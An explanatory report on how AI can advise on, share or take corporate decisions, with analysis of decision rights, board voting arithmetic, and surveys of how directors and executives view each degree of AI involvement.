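# Advisory, joint and autonomous AI in corporate decisions, and how directors view each

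## What does it mean for AI to advise, share or take a company's decision?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can advise on a company's decisions, share them with people, or make them itself. These roles differ in who holds the recognised power to settle a matter for the company, usually called a decision right. In an advisory role, AI supplies analysis or recommendations, and only people hold the decision right. In a joint decision, AI and people each hold part of it, for example through a vote, a weight in a combined score, or a veto. Under full autonomy, AI decides within limits that people have set, and the decision takes effect without a person's approval.

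Many companies already take advice from AI. In *When Machines Call the Shots*, a post on a Duke University blog, Mertens (2023) listed uses such as searching documents before a merger, auditing annual reports and reviewing the risk of financial instruments. Mertens also cited an Ernst & Young study for the European Commission in which 13% of responding EU companies already used AI in the boardroom and another 26% planned to. Those figures are more than three years old, and "using AI in the boardroom" could mean anything from software that shortens board papers to a system that ranks takeover targets.

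### Who decides what in a company

Large companies divide decisions among shareholders, a board of directors and executives. Shareholders own the company and elect the board to govern it on their behalf, while executives run it from day to day under a chief executive. Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* describes the board as responsible for all but the most fundamental decisions.

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, described how companies divide decisions among shareholders, the board and executives. Shareholders generally keep the right to vote on board members, the auditor, mergers and new stock issues, and leave the rest to the board. The board delegates most of the running of the company to executives but keeps the right to approve and monitor major policies, and to hire, fire and pay the top managers.

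Shareholders bear most of a company's gains and losses because they receive whatever remains after it has paid everyone else. The managers who propose and carry out decisions may bear little of either, so without a check they might serve themselves at the shareholders' expense. Thousands of shareholders could in principle check the managers themselves, but involving them all would cost too much and most lack the expertise, so they delegate the job to a board.

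Fama and Jensen split each decision into four steps. Suppose a company is thinking of buying a smaller rival for $200 million.

- Initiation is the making of proposals. The head of strategy suggests the purchase.
- Ratification is the choice of which proposals will go ahead. The board approves the purchase.
- Implementation is the carrying out of what the board ratified. Executives sign the contract and combine the two businesses.
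- Monitoring is the measurement of how the decision-makers performed, together with the rewards that follow. Two years later the board compares the rival's profits with the forecast and sets the chief executive's bonus.

The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps "decision management". They call ratification and monitoring "decision control". Their main hypothesis is that where decision-makers do not bear much of the financial result, organisations survive by giving decision management and decision control to different people.

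AI can enter at any of these steps. A system that proposes takeover targets works at initiation, and however good its proposals are, it only advises as long as the board is free to choose among them or refuse them all. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps and can act through software tools, may work at implementation, where it makes many small choices that nobody approves individually. AI can also have power in monitoring. If its scores of division heads automatically set their bonuses, it would be deciding their pay. For the large matters that reach a board, though, ratification is the most important step, because it turns a proposal into the company's decision.

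### Testing for the three degrees

Two questions sort most arrangements. Who can settle the matter? And who can block it?

| Degree | Who can settle the matter | Who can block it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory role | People, with or without the AI's agreement | People only | An AI ranks five takeover targets, and the board buys one or none |
| Joint decision | People and AI under a rule that counts both | Depends on the rule: either side, or both | An investment needs both the board's approval and the AI's |
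| Full autonomy | The AI, within its limits | Nobody in advance, though people can change the limits or switch the system off | An AI agent buys raw materials up to a monthly cap |

Joint decisions vary more than advisory or autonomous ones. Fama and Jensen noted that an organisation can delegate a decision to several agents together, as in a committee, or split it into parts and give the parts to different agents. Both arrangements can include AI. A board might give an AI one vote among seven, or executives might draw up a shortlist of suppliers and let the AI make the final pick.

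When a company weights the directors' and the AI's scores, each side's power to block a project depends on both the weights and the total needed for approval, so the AI's weight alone doesn't show how much power it has. Say a company scores each investment from 0 to 10, gives the directors' average score a weight of 60% and the AI's score a weight of 40%, and goes ahead if the total reaches 6. If the AI gives a project 2, the directors need an average of about 8.7 to approve it. If the AI gives it 0, they need a perfect 10, so the AI comes close to having a veto. The directors do have a veto, because the total cannot rise above 4 if they all give a project 0.

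The degree of AI autonomy is classified separately for each matter, because the same software might advise on acquisitions and buy advertising on its own authority. People's ability to switch the system off does not affect the classification, since they can do so under all three degrees. Similarly, a board's power to dismiss its chief executive does not mean that the board takes every decision the chief executive takes.

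### Other people's labels

Writers on company law and management classify the roles of AI in several ways, and they use the same words for different things. The meaning of "advisory" varies the most.

*Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (Petrin, 2019) set out three roles for AI on corporate boards. According to the summary in *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), "assisted" AI only offers suggestions, "advisory" AI shares decision rights with people, and "autonomous" AI takes all the decision rights. In this report's terms, Petrin's "assisted" AI counts as advisory, and Petrin's "advisory" AI takes part in a joint decision.

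Other writers draw the line between advising and deciding differently. Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions* uses the same three levels but calls the middle one "advisory or augmented", and allows either that the directors decide or that directors and AI "co-determine" the result. Mertens also has a middle level, "augmented", at which AI informs the board's judgment but has no decision rights of its own. Both legal scholars credit the scheme to the AI specialist Anand Rao, but they differ on whether AI at the middle level can decide anything. *Unlocking the Potential of Augmented Intelligence* (Ahdadou, Aajly and Tahrouch, 2023) uses "augmented" and "advisory" as synonyms for a collaboration that does not replace people. A shareholder who reads that a company has "advisory AI" on its board therefore cannot tell whether the AI has a vote.

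Another problem with these ladders is that their bottom rungs are set apart by the kind of work rather than by who decides. Zhao and Mertens both reserve "assisted" for administrative tasks. Petrin, in *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary on Oxford's law faculty blog, distinguishes administrative work, which means routine tasks such as scheduling, allocating resources and reporting, from judgment work, which calls for creative, analytical, strategic and interpersonal skills. This distinction helps in assessing what AI can do, but it is little help in identifying who holds decision-making power. Petrin also notes that writers on AI and management broadly accept that administrative work will become AI's exclusive domain. If so, AI would have the most autonomy in the tasks these ladders place at the bottom.

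*Toward Artificial Governance?* (Hilb, 2020) offers five scenarios in place of three roles: assisted, augmented, amplified, autonomous and autopoietic intelligence. They forecast how AI may shape the governance of organisations "today, tomorrow and beyond", so they are less suited to classifying an arrangement that a company has already adopted. "Autopoietic" is a term from biology for a system that produces and maintains itself. Taken literally, it would go beyond full autonomy as defined here, because an AI that remakes itself need not stay within limits that people have set. Finer scales continue to appear, such as the six levels of AI authority in *Governance in the Age of AI Leadership* (Huseby, 2026). More levels do not help much if it remains unclear who can settle a matter at each one.

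Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, took a different approach and sorted arrangements by the order in which people and AI act. They describe three structures:

- full delegation, in which people hand the decision to AI;
- sequential decisions, in which one side's output becomes the other's input, with either the AI or the people going first;
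- aggregation, which combines the separate decisions of people and AI into one.

They say the right structure depends on five things: how precisely people can specify the range of possible answers, whether anyone must be able to interpret the process and the outcome, how many alternatives there are, how fast the decision must be made, and whether the process must give the same result each time.

Full delegation to AI corresponds to full autonomy, and aggregation is a kind of joint decision. In *Human-AI Ensembles*, Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) describe aggregation as "a division of labor without specialization", in which several decision-makers solve the same problem and pool their answers. They argue that pooling can help even when neither people nor AI are clearly more accurate.

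Decisions that the AI and the board make in sequence are harder to classify. Suppose an AI cuts 500 possible acquisitions to 10, and the board then picks one. The AI is advising if the board can still choose one of the 490 companies it rejected. But if company rules confine the board to the ten, the decision is joint, because the AI can veto any candidate. The decision is also joint if directors choose the ten and the AI picks the winner, since each side again holds part of the right to decide.

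| Term used here | Petrin, as Zheng and colleagues report | Mertens | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory role | Assisted | Assisted, augmented | AI first, then people, if people can revive what the AI dropped |
| Joint decision | Advisory | Autonomous, if the AI is one director among several people | Aggregation, and sequences in which each side's choice binds the other |
| Full autonomy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Full delegation |

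The Mertens column lists an AI appointed as a director as autonomous because it would have its own decision rights, but one AI among six human directors could not decide anything without the support of some of them. Mertens's separate terms for whole boards are clearer. A hybrid board seats people and AI side by side, a fused board replaces all the human directors with a single algorithm, and an artificial board consists of several AI directors, perhaps from different manufacturers. A hybrid board would take joint decisions, while the other two would have full autonomy, provided that people still set their limits.

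Petrin goes further with "fused management", in which one body of software does the work of both the board and the executives. In Fama and Jensen's terms, that would give all four steps to the same decision-maker, a combination they expect organisations to avoid when decision-makers do not bear the results. Petrin answers that properly programmed software would greatly reduce the losses that arise when managers pursue their own interests, so a board to watch over managers would matter less. That argument depends heavily on the programming, and somebody would still have to monitor whether the software pursued what shareholders wanted.

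### Formal and real authority

The tests above concern rights, but someone can have the right to make a decision without controlling it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole introduced the standard terms in 1997, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. The gap between the two comes largely from differences in information. For example, a chief executive may have formal authority over every new hire but meet none of the candidates. The chief executive will then mostly approve the department head's choice, which gives the department head most of the real authority.

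An AI that only advises can end up making the decision in practice. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, cite a limited body of studies in which people showed little ability to combine AI-based information with their own reasoning and tended to rely fully on the AI's advice, especially on number-heavy questions. Board papers contain many such questions, so if directors behave the same way, an AI with no formal authority could effectively decide a good share of what comes before them.

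The three degrees here are defined by formal authority, meaning who holds the right to decide, because a company can write that down. Real authority is hard to observe and can change from one meeting or director to the next. How much control the AI has in practice often differs from its formal authority, so it is a separate question to ask about each degree.

### Three arrangements that are hard to classify

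#### A recommendation that people almost always approve

Kindylidi (2020) described this arrangement in *Smart Companies*, before large language models were common. The paper compares two boards. The first receives the AI's suggestion, reviews the information separately and makes up its own mind. The second is expected to follow the suggestion unless it finds a fault, such as a malfunction or an unfair result. This expectation may be informal, because the company has come to trust the AI or because the decision needs a fast answer from a lot of data. It may also be official, written into the company's articles of association or a shareholders' agreement.

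By the tests above, the AI's role is advisory if the second board is only informally expected to follow it, because the board can still refuse for any reason, even if it never does. If the articles oblige the board to follow the AI unless the board finds a fault, the decision is joint, because the board has lost part of its right to decide and can veto only for limited reasons.

The informal version, in which people approve the AI's suggestions out of habit, is more troubling because from outside it looks the same as careful review. Petrin thought that moving from AI that suggests expert decisions to AI that makes them was "not an insurmountable step", and habitual approval shows how short that step can be. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, asks what it would look like for a board to own a decision when an AI has devised the strategies, compared the options and suggested the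 best one, possibly by a method the directors do not understand.

A company that wants to know whether its directors hold real authority should look at how they handled the AI's bad recommendations, because the approval rate alone is not enough to tell. Suppose 5 of an AI's 100 recommendations are bad. A careful board that rejects only those five approves 95%, and a board that signs everything approves 100%. A company could easily miss that difference. Checking the bad recommendations is hard, though, because the company may learn which ones they were only years later.

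#### A default that takes effect unless someone objects

An AI reorders the company's spending plan each week and sends it to the finance director, and the plan takes effect after 48 hours unless the finance director objects. This sounds like full autonomy because nobody has to approve the plan, although the finance director also has what sounds like a veto.

A decision is best classed as joint if a particular person has a veto, meaning that they get notice, time and the power to stop the decision before it takes effect. If people can only reverse the decision afterwards or replace it with another, they have a right of override, and the AI has decided with full autonomy. The difference matters most when a decision is hard to undo. A company can cancel next month's advertising, but it can't easily take back a public bid for a rival.

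The veto can become meaningless when there are too many decisions to review. One weekly plan is easy to read in 48 hours. But if the same arrangement covered 400 purchases a day, an employee who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing them would have 72 seconds for each. The decisions would still formally be joint, but the AI would hold nearly all the real authority.

#### An AI that acts freely within a budget

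Suppose a board lets an AI agent spend up to $1 million a month on raw materials, choosing the suppliers, prices and timing itself. This is still full autonomy, because the definition includes limits set by people. Human managers also work within limits. Fama and Jensen describe budgeting systems as part of the rules that constrain decision-makers lower in an organisation. In their terms, the board ratifies a class of purchases in advance and then monitors the results.

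Above the cap, which people still set, the same agent might have to ask for approval. Its role would then be advisory for a $1.2 million purchase and autonomous for a $900,000 one, so neither label would fit the whole system.

The wording of the limit also matters. A cap of $100,000 on each purchase, with no cap on the total, would let an agent spend $5 million in 50 purchases without breaking its rule. A spending limit also wouldn't stop an agent from signing a cheap contract that ties the company to one supplier for ten years. An agent acting "within a budget" can therefore have very little freedom or quite a lot.

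### What a vote is worth

A vote is the clearest form of decision right, but an AI with a vote does not necessarily have more influence than one without, as a small calculation shows.

If a board of six people and one AI decides by simple majority, the AI's vote determines the outcome only when the people split 3–3. If each person votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of an even split is 20 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)³, where 20 is the number of ways to choose which three people vote yes.

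| Chance that each person votes yes | Chance that the AI's vote is decisive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 28% |
| 0.7 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 1.5% |

The AI's vote is most likely to be decisive at 0.5, when every director is in effect tossing a coin. Its vote quickly loses importance as the directors lean the same way, and at 0.8 it is decisive about one time in twelve.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the AI's influence. On a board of six people with no AI, a tied motion would normally fail unless the chair had a casting vote. If it would fail, adding the AI changes the result only when the people tie and the AI votes yes. For an AI that votes yes half the time, the 31% falls to about 16%, and the 8% to about 4%. The assumption that directors vote independently is also doubtful, because they read the same papers and talk before they vote, which will usually make ties rarer.

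Zheng and colleagues tested an AI with an equal vote, though not in a company. They formed ten committees, each with two English teachers and an AI, to rank three student essays. Each member read the essays alone, presented a ranking, joined a 15-minute discussion and then voted, with the majority deciding. A machine-learning model produced the AI's scores and explanations, while a hidden human operator followed fixed rules to control when it asked and answered questions. The AI could decide the result by siding with one teacher when the two disagreed, but in practice it played a secondary role. The teachers valued its opinion and thought it could make the result more objective and fair, but it could not take in their arguments or keep up with the discussion.

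Some of that rigidity came from the technology of 2023, and a current model would follow the conversation far better. The study was also small and exploratory, and it dealt with essays rather than acquisitions. Still, the AI's vote counted as much as anyone's while its contributions to the discussion counted for less, a difference the calculation ignores.

A non-voting observer may attend and speak at board meetings. Möslein recounts that in 2014 the press credited VITAL, an algorithm, with a vote at a Hong Kong investment firm, but it turned out to be an observer. An observer can never be decisive in the sense of the table, but it can affect the outcome by influencing the directors who vote. Suppose an AI observer speaks first to six directors, each of whom would otherwise vote yes with probability 0.5, and a motion needs four yes votes to pass. If a favourable recommendation raises each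 director's probability to 0.6 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.4, the motion passes 54% of the time when the AI supports it and 18% of the time when the AI opposes it, a gap of about 37 percentage points. The gap was smaller, at 31 points, on the seven-member board, where the AI had a vote but no influence on anyone else. The motion there passed 66% of the time when the AI voted yes and 34% of the time when it voted no.

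So advice that moves each director by only ten points in either direction can matter more than a vote, because the AI's vote counts once while its recommendation influences all six directors. Stronger advice can matter far more. If it moves each director's chance of voting yes to 0.8 or 0.2, the motion passes 90% of the time with the AI's support and less than 2% of the time against its opposition. This assumes that all six directors respond alike. Directors who distrust the AI, or each other's reading of it, would weaken the effect.

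An AI's advice can also shift power even if the board never hears it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) model a chief executive who privately consults an AI that has no vote or seat on the board. The AI partly replaces the board's advice, so the chief executive has less reason to share information with the directors. Companies in the model respond by making their boards less independent, which encourages the chief executive to share information again. These boards monitor less closely, and chief executives become harder to remove.

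## How comfortable are board members with each role?

Board members are much more comfortable with AI that supports their decisions than with AI that makes them. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026), which covers board members' views on seven roles that AI could play at their meetings. About half were comfortable with AI as decision support, and 13% were comfortable with it as a decision-maker.

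### The Norwegian survey

Lang and colleagues work at a research centre of the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). They ran the survey with Orgbrain, which sells software for board meetings, including a tool that transcribes the discussion, analyses it and drafts the minutes. In NHH's announcement of the results, *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms*, Kragh (2026) also names the accounting and consulting firm KPMG as a partner.

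A 33-question survey ran from 22 January to 28 February 2026. The invitation went to members and customers of Orgbrain and four other organisations, and to LinkedIn groups for board members. It reached roughly 70,000 people. Of these, 957 started the survey and 777, or about 1% of those reached, gave usable answers.

Participation was voluntary, and Lang and colleagues accept that this attracted board members already interested in AI. About 57% of respondents used AI every day. Respondents were therefore probably more favourable to AI than Norwegian board members in general, and the true share who would be comfortable with an AI decision-maker may well be below 13%. Only 16% of respondents sat on the boards of large companies, while about a third sat on those of associations, foundations, housing co-operatives and similar bodies.

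The question about AI roles drew 651 answers:

| Role for the AI | Share comfortable | Degree of AI involvement in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taker or minute writer | 60% | None |
| Interpreter or translator | 57% | None |
| Decision support | 53% | Advisory |
| Evaluator of meeting dynamics | 36% | None, or advisory |
| Compliance monitor | 33% | Advisory, unless it can block a decision |
| Meeting facilitator | 27% | None, though it can steer the discussion |
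| Decision-maker | 13% | Joint or fully autonomous |

The last column labels each role with this report's terms. Lang and colleagues describe comfort as falling from passive to active roles, with board members welcoming AI as a tool but not as a participant.

Comfort falls furthest, by 17 points, between decision support and the evaluation of meeting dynamics, even though an AI that comments on directors' behaviour in a meeting has no more right to decide than one that analyses a takeover. A similar fall, of 14 points, comes between facilitator and decision-maker. So directors seem to dislike being watched or managed by an AI and, separately, having an AI make decisions. Disliking an AI facilitator is reasonable even for someone who cares only about decisions, because whoever chooses the speakers and closes the debate can have a good deal of authority.

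The 13% figure for comfort with an AI decision-maker is hard to interpret. Respondents could answer "unsure", so the other 87% were not all opposed. Even for note-taking, 40% did not say they were comfortable, and some of them may object to any AI that hears confidential discussions. They would presumably object to an AI decision-maker for the same reason, whatever they thought of its judgment. The role name also doesn't specify what the AI would decide or whether it would decide alone. One respondent may have pictured a machine that replaces the whole board, another a machine with one vote in seven, and another a program that renews the office insurance.

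### Is the discomfort a matter of principle?

Lang and colleagues attribute board members' low comfort with an AI decision-maker to "a principled position about the role of human judgment in governance" rather than to a lack of knowledge about AI. They compared three groups: 360 people who had taken some AI training in the past year, 218 who wanted training but had not had it, and 65 who had neither taken it nor wanted it. Comfort was low in all three. If ignorance were the cause, trained members should have been noticeably more comfortable.

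This counts somewhat against ignorance as the main cause, but it is weak evidence for principle because at least three other motives would produce much the same pattern.

- **Legal worry.** In a separate question about AI in board work, 45% of respondents named legal consequences and liability as a concern. A course on AI does not change the law, so a director who fears answering for a machine's decision has the same reason to fear it afterwards.
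- **Distrust of accuracy.** Some 69% named accuracy and reliability. A good course teaches people what AI does well and also how it goes wrong, so it could reassure some directors and alarm others while the average stays flat.
- **Self-interest.** An AI that takes the board's decisions does the directors' job. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that when Brian Stafford, the head of the board-software company Diligent, described its new AI product to a chief executive, the reply was "I'd immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI." The chief executive was half joking, but training would not make a director any happier to hear it.

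By comparison, 36% of the Norwegian respondents named ethical considerations, probably the closest item on the list to a principled objection. The match is loose because the question covered AI use in general, and because someone may believe that only people should govern a company without calling that an ethical consideration.

The comparison is also weak because directors chose whether to train. If a course made directors five points more comfortable with AI decisions, but those who signed up had started five points less comfortable than the rest, the trained and untrained groups would look identical despite the course's effect. "Training" could also mean anything from an hour on writing prompts to a long programme on governance, and little of it may have dealt with handing decisions over to AI.

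The group that neither had nor wanted training is also small, with 65 members. If 13% of them were comfortable, that would be eight or nine people. Even with random samples, a gap of less than about nine percentage points between this group and the 360 trained members could easily be due to chance, though a gap of that size would matter when the overall figure is only 13%.

Training and comfort are associated elsewhere in the same data. Lang and colleagues sorted AI users into four types. One type, the "Professionals", was among the most comfortable with AI in active roles, and 80% of its members had received training. The researchers say they cannot tell whether training produced this outlook or attracted people who already had it. The same caution should apply to their conclusion about principle.

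Researchers could measure the effect of training by assigning it at random and surveying the same people before and afterwards. To find out why directors object, they could ask how comfortable directors would be if the law protected them from liability for the AI's decisions, if the AI had outperformed their board for five years, or if they were certain to keep their seats and fees. A director who objects on principle should give the same answer each time, while one who worries about lawsuits should be more comfortable without the liability. Most directors in the sample are not comfortable with AI making decisions, but until someone asks these questions, objection on principle is one plausible explanation.

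### How much directors already use AI

Directors use AI in their own work despite discomfort with AI decisions. In Norway, 20% of respondents used it often for board work, 38% used it occasionally, and 16% were experimenting. This use was mostly clerical, with 43% of users using it to draft communications and 40% to read ahead or summarise board papers, compared with 20% to assess risks and 19% to plan strategic scenarios.

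In other surveys, estimates of how many directors use AI for board work range from 40% to 92%. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports the 40% figure, from PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026). Much higher figures come from OnBoard (2026), a board-software company, and from Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, which covers a survey conducted with Diligent's research institute. For Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, mainly asked company secretaries and in-house lawyers rather than directors.

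| Survey | Who answered | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | About 600 directors of US public companies | 40% use AI in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier | Audit, tax and consulting services |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% used generative AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025 | Publications and events for directors; its partner Diligent sells board software |
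| OnBoard | Board directors | 92% used AI for board work in the past six months, up from 69% in 2025 | Board software |
| Deloitte | 73 respondents from public companies, mainly secretaries and lawyers | 71% did not know whether their board had used AI for meeting-related work in the past six months | Audit and consulting services |

Differences in the questions explain some of the spread. A director who once asked ChatGPT to explain an accounting rule before a meeting has "used generative AI for board work in the past six months", but may not think of that as using AI in an oversight role. The choice of respondents probably matters too. The two highest figures come from surveys backed by board-software companies, which benefit if people believe that directors already use AI and need a safer place to do it. PwC also has an interest, since it advises boards on AI, but its sample is nearly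 six times the size of Corporate Board Member's. Its 40% is the safer figure for regular use by American directors. The higher figures may be closer to the share who have tried AI at all.

Deloitte's 71% is compatible with any of these. Company secretaries can see what happens in the meeting and on company systems, but not whether a director uses a personal ChatGPT account at home. In Norway, 82% of those who answered a question about AI tools said they used publicly available ones such as ChatGPT.

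Company rules on boards' use of AI are lagging. Deloitte found that 47% of public companies did not expressly support AI in board and committee work, and another 25% allowed it informally without providing standard tools. About half had no AI policy or guidance specific to the board. Only 8% set an expectation that a person would review AI output, validate its sources or check its accuracy. In Norway, 53% of respondents said AI had never been on their board's agenda, so their answers about AI decision-makers are mostly personal opinions rather than positions their boards have debated.

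The lack of checking matters because advice alone can give AI real authority. A director who refuses to give AI a vote may still walk into the meeting knowing only what was in an AI summary of a 200-page board pack. Some directors see the danger. When PwC asked directors to pick up to three AI risks that concerned them most, 35% chose overreliance on AI that weakens human judgment, compared with 69% for cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property, and 44% for heavy investment without clear returns.

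PwC recommends that AI support the board's decisions rather than replace them, and few directors in the Norwegian sample would disagree. Executives seem to want boards to make more use of AI as an adviser. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey with the business research group The Conference Board, found that 99% of executives surveyed thought the board should use AI for oversight.

### What the 84% and 49% figures measure

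Some readers have taken two other numbers as evidence that boards are already handing decisions to AI. Both come from a survey by Board Intelligence, a London company that sells boards advice and software, including AI tools. It surveyed 405 people at organisations with revenues above £50 million in the UK, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. The company often calls them all "directors" in its publicity, but they included chief executives and chief financial officers as well as non-executive directors, who are board members outside the company's management.

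*Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026), the company's own release, reports that 84% of respondents said their boards had *discussed* which decisions should remain "human-led" and which should be "AI-led".

The 49% figure is not in the release. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) describes it as the share of directors who are reviewing which of the board's decisions people should keep leading as AI improves. This is the best guide to the figure's meaning because Jørgensen is a managing director at Board Intelligence. Birchall's wording is almost the same.

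Other outlets reported this review as adoption. Board Stewardship's *Four In Five U.K. Boards Assess AI's Role In Corporate Decision-Making* said that 49% had moved beyond discussion and were implementing AI in decision-making. Its headline also described the sample as U.K. boards, although it came from four regions. Chandler (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, wrote that 49% had reached "the implementation stage", but explained in the same sentence that this meant discussing which parts of decision-making to delegate.

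Chandler's breakdown does help to show how the numbers fit together:

- 49% were actively discussing what to delegate;
- 34% had discussed the matter without formally proposing any changes;
- 15% had discussed it but left any action to management.

The first two add up to 83%, which matches the 84%, allowing for rounding. The 49% is therefore almost certainly the more active part of the 84%, not a separate group that has gone on to adopt something. Arab News' *Middle East boards leading UK, US on AI governance plans* reports regional results with the same structure. Among Saudi respondents, 68% said their boards were actively reviewing the question, and another 26% said their boards had already discussed it.

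Neither figure measures comfort. A board that discussed the question and concluded that AI should lead nothing would still count towards both. "AI-led" could also mean either that an AI drafts the first proposal or that it has the final say. Pantelides, a senior director at Board Intelligence, told Chandler that boards are mostly not prepared to delegate decisions on mergers, culture, leadership, strategy or crisis response. That fits the Norwegian results much better than "implementation" does, but it is one person's impression, and Pantelides works for a company that makes products for advising boards.

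### The missing question about joint decisions

Directors' views on joint decisions are largely unmeasured, and no published survey appears to cover advisory, joint and autonomous AI side by side. Lang and colleagues come closest, but they go straight from AI that supports decisions to AI that makes them, without mentioning AI that has a vote, a weight in the decision or a veto. Board Intelligence offers a choice between human-led and AI-led decisions, with no option for shared ones. PwC and Deloitte mostly ask about use, skills, risks and policies.

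Directors' comfort with joint decision-making does not necessarily lie between 53% and 13%, because joint arrangements differ greatly in how much power they take from the board. If an AI can veto acquisitions but not approve them, the board may lose a deal it wanted but cannot be forced into one it opposed. If the AI has a casting vote, it can bind half the directors to a purchase they voted against. A cautious director might welcome the veto as an extra safeguard but refuse the casting vote, or might find both intolerable. A survey question about "shared decisions" in general would not distinguish between these arrangements.

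The evidence is a handful of opinions from people who work with boards, many of whom have something to sell. Pippa Begg, the chief executive of Board Intelligence, told Birchall that AI could eventually sit in on meetings and interrupt when it disagreed, but that a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap". INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* predicts that every board will eventually have an AI member, "perhaps one with a vote". The article followed interviews with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads between June and September 2024. Most of them saw AI as peripheral to their work, and their main worries were information leaks, biased data and AI's dependence on the past. The prediction is therefore the article's own rather than the interviewees', and INSEAD, the business school behind it, sells a course called "AI for Boards".

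A few boards have given a bot a seat and a vote anyway, according to Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers. He told Birchall this was "very uncommon". Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, said some boards had reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. The AI was an adviser if the directors only wanted another opinion before voting again, but if they had agreed to follow its recommendation, they gave it a casting vote on that decision, possibly without thinking of it as one.

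## How much of a decision would executives and managers give to AI?

Executives mostly want AI to inform and challenge their strategic decisions, and very few expect it to make those decisions in the next few years. Managers accept more sharing when researchers ask them to divide a decision by percentage, giving AI between 30% and 50% of the weight on average. Some surveys report much higher figures, such as the 94% of chief executives who thought AI could advise them at least as well as a board member, but most of these figures don't measure willingness to give up a decision.

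### What top executives expect

The survey closest to boardroom decisions is Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026). Capgemini, a consulting and IT services company, surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, in August and September 2025. The executives worked in 16 countries, at organisations with revenues above $10 billion. The survey covered strategic decisions, which Capgemini defined as high-impact choices such as entering a market, making a major investment or buying another company.

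Capgemini asked what role AI primarily plays in each executive's own decision-making, and what role they expect it to play in one to three years:

| AI's main role | Now | In one to three years | Degree of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and analysis | 41% | 14% | Advisory |
| Help with emails, meeting notes and documents | 29% | 1% | None |
| Augmenting strategic thinking, forecasting impact | 23% | 40% | Advisory |
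| Challenging proposed decisions, simulating scenarios | 6% | 38% | Advisory |
| Semi-autonomous decisions under human supervision | 1% | 6% | Depends on the supervision |
| Autonomous decisions without human supervision | 0% | 1% | Full autonomy |

Nearly all of the expected change is towards AI giving more demanding advice. The share who mainly use AI to augment or challenge their thinking would rise from 29% to 78%, while only 7% expect AI's main role to be making decisions, with or without supervision.

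The 1% is about five people. Capgemini Research Institute describes it as the share who say AI could make "certain strategic decisions" autonomously, but the question was about AI's primary role. An executive who expects AI mainly to criticise plans, but also to set a few regional budgets alone, would be in the 38%. The share who expect AI to make at least some strategic decisions alone could therefore be well above 1%.

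"Semi-autonomous" is ambiguous too. It could mean that an executive approves each decision, which makes the AI an adviser, or that the AI is fully autonomous but an executive can override it when something looks wrong.

Executives mostly consult AI outside meetings. In the same survey, 17% actively used it in their own strategic decisions, but only 7% said their leadership groups actively used it in all meetings. Respondents expected these figures to reach 38% and 24% within three years. For now, executives get much of the AI's advice privately, like the chief executive in Ferreira and Li's model, who consults an AI without the board.

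### When the AI disagrees

How executives respond when AI contradicts them is a better guide to its real authority than the role they assign it. Capgemini Research Institute found that:

- 39% share their reasoning with the AI, look into the basis for its recommendation and work with it towards a better decision;
- 27% discuss the recommendation with their team and reach a joint decision;
- 17% have the AI rerun the analysis or produce a new recommendation;
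- 16% override it;
- 1% follow it.

Capgemini adds the 39% and the 17% together and says that 56% "collaborate" with AI. These executives converse with AI but keep the whole decision right, and the "joint decision" in the second answer is one they make with colleagues.

However, the 1% is a poor estimate of how often executives end up following the AI's recommendation. An executive who argues with an AI for twenty minutes may end up agreeing with it, and would still be counted in the 39%. Capgemini cites Harvard research on "persuasion bombing", in which a user tries to check an AI's answer but ends up being persuaded by the AI. Rerunning the analysis could be a sensible check, or a way of asking again until the AI gives the answer the executive wanted. The figures are also self-reported, and few people like to say that they simply do what a machine recommends.

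### Why managers settle near 70/30

Surveys of directors leave out shared decisions, but psychologists have studied how managers view them. Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, ran five studies with 1,025 managers in total. They varied the weight that people and a machine each had in a decision, and measured how acceptable managers found each split. They also measured preferences with a slider that set the machine's weight from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point.

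Managers' acceptance rose as the human share of the decision increased to about 70%, then levelled off. On average, they were about as willing to accept a machine with 30% of the weight as one with none. The 30% is therefore closer to the most they would comfortably give to AI than to an ideal share.

The most likely explanation is that managers want a secure majority of the say rather than sole control. At 70% they already have one, and taking the last 30% from the machine would lose its contribution without making them feel much more in charge. Many managers may also have seen little practical difference between 70% and 90%, in which case the flat part of the curve is weaker evidence of their preferences. Managers' acceptance of a 70/30 split doesn't show whether it leads to better decisions.

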